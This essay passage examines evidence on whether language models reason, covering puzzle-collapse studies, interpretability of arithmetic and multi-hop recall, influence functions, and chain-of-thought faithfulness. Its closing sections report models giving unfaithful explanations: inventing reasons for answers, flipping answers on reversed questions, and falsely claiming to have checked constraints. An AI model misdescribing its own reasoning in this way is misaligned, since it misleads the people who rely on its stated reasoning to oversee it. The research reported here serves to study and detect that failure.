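A dispute about long chains became one of the best-known arguments over whether reasoning models reason. It began with Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple. They wanted problems whose difficulty they could adjust without changing the rules, and chose four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
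- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to change places, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the exercise in rearranging stacks on which GPT-4 did badly when the names changed.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. On easy puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better, even when the others could use the same number of tokens. On hard puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Close to that point, they also began to write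 less, although they were well below their token limit.

Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help, which suggests that the models struggled to carry out the method, not to find it. Oddly, Claude made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. It also almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are probably scarce on the web. On that reading, how hard a puzzle is for a model depends on what its training text contained, as one would expect from the majority argument. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* welcomed the study as proof that even the newer models fail to reason reliably beyond their training data.

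Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. The study had included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every failure to solve them against the models. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped because they expected to. At about 10 tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks needs some 330,000 tokens, far above the limit of 64,000. One model had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one.

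The objection about impossible puzzles is right, and Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the test to fewer than six pairs. The objection about length is weaker. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first error typically came around move 40, where the model made a wrong move rather than choosing to stop writing. The program is also weak evidence, because textbooks print it so often that a model could recall it. Lawsen also ran only a few trials.

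Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the limit on output, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together struggled with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

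The River Crossing results were very different once the puzzles had solutions. With a boat that held four, the model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, which took nearly 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a boat that held two. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three.

The model had probably not read a solution for 100 pairs, so stored answers are a poor explanation of this success. But the 100-pair puzzle has a simple repeating solution in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back. Every actor always travels with their own agent, so nobody is ever in danger. This rule requires a boat for four. With a boat for three, the player has to search for a sequence that works. A model using a heuristic would therefore solve the very long puzzle and fail the short one. So would a model with a general but easily overwhelmed ability to search, because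 the short puzzles also have the fewest ways to succeed.

### Whether a collapse means a change of method

Even a sudden drop in accuracy can result from a constant error rate per move. DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks 18.2 percent of the time, and never with nine. If its errors were independent, its accuracy with eight disks would be about 99.3 percent per move. At that rate, it would solve the nine-disk puzzle, which takes 511 moves, about 3 percent of the time. It would then fail all 25 attempts nearly half the time, which is enough to explain the drop to zero.

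Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They again found high accuracy on easy versions and abrupt falls, often of more than 50 percent, beyond a certain difficulty. They had predicted that accuracy would decline gradually if a model used a real algorithm and collapse if it used heuristics. This prediction is wrong for the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A system that follows the correct algorithm but slips once in 1,000 moves would succeed 78 percent of the time with eight disks, 36 percent with ten and 2 percent with twelve. Their finding that gains on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others is better evidence for heuristics.

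Independent slips cannot be the full explanation either, because they don't explain why Claude failed earlier with twelve disks than with ten. Random token sampling is not the cause, since DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse at the Tower of Hanoi with the temperature set to zero, which removes that randomness.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in a model's attention build up as the task gets longer, and that the model errs once their total crosses a threshold. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length c, a noise rate r and the number q of plausible wrong directions. When q is 2, it simplifies to

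accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r at 0.0001, this gives a curve that stays high and then drops quickly. The last column gives independent errors with the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length | Errors that build up | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

On this account, a model can use one method throughout and still appear to collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks, including list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted well in most cases, but the results sometimes deviated from it systematically, and in one case it failed completely. Good fits do not prove the explanation, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves. The researchers also found some evidence that models switch between inconsistent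 methods in arithmetic.

OMEGA includes evidence that models fail for reasons other than accumulating slips. Sun and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix-rank problems and had another model label each line of the chains of thought. Calculation made up about 65 percent of the text on the easiest problems but less than 40 percent on the hardest, where guesses about the final answer took up more of the text. The calculations were more accurate on the harder problems. So at least on this task, the model failed partly because it switched from working out the answer to guessing it.

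Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher, told Quanta Magazine that a quirk in the training of now obsolete models caused the Apple results, and that models from GPT-5.5 on don't have the problem. He gave no figures, and his employer sells such models. The study by Utsho and colleagues doesn't test his claim, because the newest OpenAI model in it is older than GPT-5.5. Bubeck himself says it would be interesting to revisit the results. A rerun should record where the first error occurs and include short puzzles that need search, since a model could master the Tower of Hanoi just by executing one rule more reliably. Kambhampati expects newer models to get further, but he attributes this to more training examples and cleverer rewards, not to the models having learned the algorithm.

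### Attempts, checkers and unsolved problems

If a problem has never been solved, its solution can't be in the training text, so solving it rules out stored answers more firmly than solving any altered riddle. The model could still have used a bundle of heuristics, especially if a program can check the results of many attempts.

Combining a model with a checker can make its output far more reliable. A model that finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts will find at least one in 5,000 attempts more than 99 percent of the time. If a checker discards all the incorrect proofs, the user nearly always gets a correct one, even though most of the model's attempts fail. The checker explains why the output is sound, but not how the model found the correct proof. If a proof needs 30 choices among ten options each, blind guessing would succeed once in 10³⁰ attempts. A model that succeeds once in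 1,000 is guided by something, though this may still be a set of partial rules.

Kambhampati and Mitchell both point out that ordinary software often guides and checks today's strongest systems. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Google DeepMind also worked with the mathematician Terence Tao on 67 problems, using AI to rediscover or improve on known solutions. A rediscovered solution is weaker evidence than an improved one, because it may have been in the training text.

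The unit distance problem better supports the view that a model can reason by itself. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square give four such pairs, but arranging them as two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. The general problem had been open for decades when a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved it in May 2026, in one shot according to Quanta Magazine. When the magazine asked Bubeck whether Lean had checked the results, he replied that the model reasons like a human, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

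If the model really needed only one attempt and no outside checker, repeated guessing doesn't explain the proof. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a 500-step proof would succeed less than 1 percent of the time, so the model must have been more accurate than that or have corrected itself. A valid proof is also sound by definition, unlike a correct number at the end of a calculation, which may be luck.

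But a single success is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model failed to solve. A model with a 1 percent chance on each of 100 open problems would solve at least one 63 percent of the time. Outsiders also can't examine the model's original chain of thought, because OpenAI instead released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models. And a new proof can still combine familiar techniques, as most proofs by mathematicians do. The result rules out a stored proof and makes a narrow heuristic unlikely, but it doesn't show how wide a range of problems the model's methods cover.

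### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is designed to test how well a system copes with unfamiliar situations. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, at least two people without special training solved each of its 135 environments.

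ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models failed. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified that objects moved as mirror images, but then considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi, and never acted on the right idea. In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 settled too readily on one idea, that it was seeing some kind of progress timer, and based its opening clicks on it. Both models interpreted new games in terms of familiar things, as people do, but they lacked a reliable way to test an idea and then keep or drop it.

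The analysis covers only these two models, so we can't infer from it how later ones would do. If a model did well on games absent from its training data, it could not have memorized their solutions, but it would be harder to rule out that it relied on broad heuristics. A developer can train a model on many similar games, where it could learn habits that help in most of them, such as trying each key once and watching what moves. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models did very well on an earlier kind of visual puzzle by using surface-level shortcuts, so a high score on new puzzles doesn't guarantee that a model has found the rule the designers intended.

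An explanation of a high score also has to account for the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. A game can run for many moves, and a model can only use what is still in its context. Software that keeps the useful parts there works like a person's notebook. The combined system could still be reasoning, but its score would not measure the model alone.

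## Evidence from inside the models and from their training data

A high score on unfamiliar problems can come from broad heuristics or from a general procedure. To find out which, researchers can examine the numbers inside a model while it works on a question. A pattern in those numbers may reflect information that the model never uses, so researchers also change part of the computation and check whether the answer changes as their explanation predicts.

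### Adding by rotation

Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a very small transformer to do this kind of sum on a clock with 113 hours. The network learned from 30 percent of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

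The researchers then worked out how the network did it. It represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. At frequency k, the sum a + b gives a candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. A single frequency separates the candidates poorly. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network mainly uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

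When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, while removing the others improved performance slightly. Stored answers can't explain this, since the network had never seen most of the sums and used the same five frequencies for all of them. It had learned a general procedure, though only for addition with a single modulus.

The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the rotation method, and finally lost the memorised answers because the training penalised large weights. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in this last phase, so for a while the network contained a general procedure that its test score did not reflect.

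Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn a different mechanism for modular addition.

Networks that multiply on such a clock at first seemed to use a much messier method, involving every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the way researchers had analysed the networks. If the number of hours is prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. On a clock with 7 hours, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers analyse the networks in terms of exponents, only a few frequencies matter, much as in addition. A computation can therefore look messy because researchers have described it in the wrong terms,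 and this possibility also complicates findings about larger models.

### Addition and subtraction in language models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports something much less tidy in four models from the Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J families. To find the parts that do arithmetic, the researchers ran a model on a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component matters. The parts they identified account for about 96 percent of the performance of Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely. In its later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, are enough.

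Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. It takes several such rules to give the answer. For example, if one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 satisfies all three.

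Switching off all the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer for each problem brought accuracy close to zero, far lower than switching off the same number of randomly chosen important neurons did. When Llama3-8B made mistakes, it still had relevant neurons, but together they gave the right answer less support.

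These results suggest that the models use a bundle of heuristics. The same neurons help with many problems, so the models aren't looking up each answer separately. The errors are also hard to reconcile with a complete procedure. However, Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rules, and they acknowledge that these may not match the model's own. They also point out that these models read a multi-digit number as a single token, whereas the method taught in school works on separate digits. A model that reads one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

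Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more orderly account of three mid-sized language models. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase, where height increases steadily and direction repeats with every turn. Their experiments indicate that this representation has a strong causal role in addition and subtraction. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helix, much as the small network adds angles.

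In response to an earlier finding of this type, Nikankin and colleagues had argued that periodic features are only part of the mechanism. The two accounts may be compatible, because a neuron that favours results ending in 8 could get that information from a position on the helix. The remaining disagreement would then be about how the model combines such pieces of information.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, also splits addition into parts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes parallel paths, one of which estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 leave 95 as the only possible answer. Neither path gives the exact sum alone, but together they always do if the last digit is always right and the estimate is always less than 5 away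 from the true sum. Two heuristics can therefore form a complete procedure for the range of numbers on which both are accurate enough.

### Two steps without writing them down

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could infer that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

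Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in several unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. It has 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as "Texas". Tracing the connections between features suggested that "Dallas" activates "Texas", and that "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin".

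They tested this in Claude. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, taken from a question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

The answer depends on an intermediate conclusion and changes as the question requires, as we would expect from basing accounts of reasoning. A single stored link from Dallas to Austin would not produce this result. This is good evidence of a small inference procedure, although each step is a recalled fact. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from the question to the answer alongside the two-step route. The same output can therefore have two sources, so there may be no single answer to whether the model recalled it or inferred it.

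In another test, Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude started the second line, and changing them at that point changed how the line ended. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined. So a model trained to predict one token at a time can still compute something about later tokens.

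These examples show that the mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases that worked. The readable substitute also reproduces the original model imperfectly, so the strongest evidence comes from the changes they made to Claude itself.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

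A model may have a good method for one task but be unable to use it for a related one. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton's laws also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned something like Newton's laws.

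Researchers trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. When they gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

They also gave it forces from many other solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered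 Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had heuristics for particular tasks. Their finding is strong evidence that it has no reusable law of gravity, but weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits, because fitting ellipses, as Kepler did, is a general way to predict orbits without using forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study of why the forces failed to emerge, also distinguishes geometric fits from the laws behind them.

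The test was also unfair in one respect, because Newton's formula for the force includes the planet's own mass. That mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so a model can infer very little about it from the positions. A model that knew the law could still get the size of the force wrong for an unfamiliar planet. But this doesn't explain why a formula would leave out the distance, which can be calculated directly from the positions.

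Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a model's useful knowledge may not extend beyond its training task. Models trained on lists of moves usually predicted legal ones. Vafa and colleagues then trained such a model to reconstruct the board. It often got some pieces wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the same legal moves. The model had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, and learning the rest would have done little to reduce its training loss.

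### Which documents influence an answer

Training data provides another way to tell whether a model is recalling an answer or applying a learned method. If it is recalling the answer, the documents that most influence its output should contain that answer. If it is applying a method, the most influential documents should demonstrate the method, and the same ones should influence its answers to many questions.

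The obvious test is to delete a document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. This would be far too expensive for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function. It calculates how the weights would shift if one document had counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the log-probability f of the answer:

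influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

∇L(x) describes how a change in each weight affects the loss on document x, and ∇f describes how the same change affects the answer. H⁻¹ adjusts for how easily training can move the weights in each direction. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss. A document has a high positive influence if learning to predict it better would also make the answer more likely.

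Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model they chose 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the model's response to each question and searched the top 500 for the answer:

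| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found results of intermediate steps in documents ranked outside the top 500. A lack of answers in the documents therefore does not fully explain the low figures for reasoning.

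The influential documents often explained a method instead. The slope of a line through two points is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents that gave this formula or code for it were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. The similar appearance of the slope questions doesn't fully explain this correlation, since similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning mostly lacked it, but some of the correlation did seem to come from the way the steps were laid out.

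Ruis and colleagues searched a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so the most influential documents might lie outside it. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially because the documents they found were so relevant. They also left out the influence of post-training. In a test on fine-tuning data, retraining without the documents with the highest influence scores lowered accuracy more than retraining without randomly chosen ones, which gives the method some support.

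These findings are evidence against the idea that models retrieve stored answers, but they don't show whether the models have a general procedure. Training on worked sums could equally well produce the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. The findings do support the version of the majority argument in which the model learns the most common procedure in its training text.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that models first trained on text generated by particular algorithms became better at particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning.

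### Reasoning as a vote among paths

Training text may also supply chains of facts that no single document contains in full. In *Understanding Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) propose that a model reaches new conclusions by combining many such chains. They tested this with databases of linked facts, such as which countries are neighbours and where each is located. They left some facts out, trained small models on random walks through the remaining links, and then asked the models for the missing facts.

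For a starting point e₁ and a relation r, such as "is located in", their formula gives each possible answer e₂ the score

S(e₂ | e₁, r) = Σₕ wᵣ(h) · P(e₂ | e₁, h)

Each h is a rule for moving through the links, P is the probability that a random walk following the rule ends at e₂, and w is the rule's weight. Suppose the missing fact is a country's continent. One rule goes to a neighbour and takes its continent, which leads to Asia 75 percent of the time and Europe 25 percent. Another takes the continent of a neighbour's neighbour, which leads to Asia 40 percent of the time and Europe 60 percent. If the first rule has weight 3 and the second has weight 1, Asia scores 2.65 and Europe 1.35.

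The models' probabilities were closer to this weighted vote than to one that treated all rules equally, and the models were generally at least as accurate as the weighted vote. Wang and colleagues also rearranged the steps of worked solutions to mathematics problems into new paths. Training on these paths improved performance on three sets of word problems.

This account combines a statistical bet with inference. The model joins facts to reach a conclusion that is missing from its data, but it gives more weight to the ways of joining them that tend to work. The conclusion can therefore be wrong even if every fact used is true. For example, inferring a country's continent from its neighbours would give the wrong answer if most of them lie on another continent. Wang and colleagues call their account "one (of many) valid ways" to explain the ability. They compared only output probabilities,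 not the computations behind them.

A model may use different processes for different answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) cites newer attribution work reporting that reasoning and retrieval compete inside reasoning models. When retrieval dominates, the model can write an explanation for an answer it has memorised.

### What the written steps contribute

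Several experiments suggest that a chain of thought often doesn't record how a model reached its answer, so researchers still need to search for circuits. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Models trained only on correct steps also sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. A 2024 study from New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps.

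The model can still be computing something useful when it outputs dots. Every extra token gives it another round of internal computation, and since dots contain no intermediate results, any useful work has to take place in the model's internal numbers. The experiments are evidence against the assumption that readable steps help because of their content. But the content could still matter on other tasks, such as the film questions, where the model needs the screenwriter's name for the next step.

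Quanta Magazine also describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which between 30 and 60 percent of the steps in openly available reasoning models had minimal causal effect on the answer. Removing half the steps barely lowered performance. Some of these steps may still have been sensible. Checking a correct sum doesn't change the total, but the check would have mattered if the sum had been wrong.

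*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a way to find reasoning steps that come too late to affect the answer. Researchers cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and have the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing after the third of ten sentences, the last seven are probably post-hoc, meaning the model wrote them after the conclusion was fixed.

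Post-hoc steps can still be faithful, meaning they correctly describe how the model reached its answer, and steps that affect the answer can be unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the two problems tend to arise on different questions. The model mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought when it already leaned strongly towards one answer, while unfaithful steps were more likely when it leaned only weakly.

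### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful steps without planting hints or editing the text. They gave 4,834 pairs of questions to 15 models from six developers and, for comparison, to a base model. The second question in each pair reversed the order of two things in the first.

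One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. One of them gave the reason that the two are in different hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. One response gave the reason that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents.

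The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that kind. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49 percent of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small budget for extended reasoning, on 0.04 percent (two pairs). Claude was unfaithful slightly more often with a much larger budget. It then sometimes invented reasons for an answer, whereas with the small budget it had often declined to answer for lack of information.

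A change in word order might instead lead a model to recall different facts, which it then follows faithfully. Arcuschin and colleagues concede they have not established whether the facts determine the answer or the answer determines the facts. But in a median of 18 percent of the unfaithful pairs, the models kept the same facts and changed only the argument. The researchers could also partly detect the bias inside a model before it began to write. The low rates don't prove that the other chains of thought were faithful, since a model can give consistent answers for reasons it never mentions.

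The researchers also found unsound shortcuts in models' answers to difficult competition mathematics problems. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and concluded that only n = 1 works. The answer is correct, but the argument is unsound. When the researchers showed steps like this to the stronger models in a new conversation, the models classified them as illogical. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often but still took some.

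Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using a chain of thought to discount answers when the argument has an obvious gap. They advise against using it to certify answers, because even a tidy argument may have played no part in producing the answer.

An unfaithful chain of thought shows only that the text misdescribes how the model reached its answer. The model could have recalled the answer, used heuristics, or made an inference that it did not write down, as Claude did when it went from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Similarly, a person might add 36 and 59 in her head by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1, then explain the sum to a child by carrying from the ones column. Her explanation is unfaithful, but she did work out the answer. To find out whether a model worked out its answer, researchers have to change something inside it, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.
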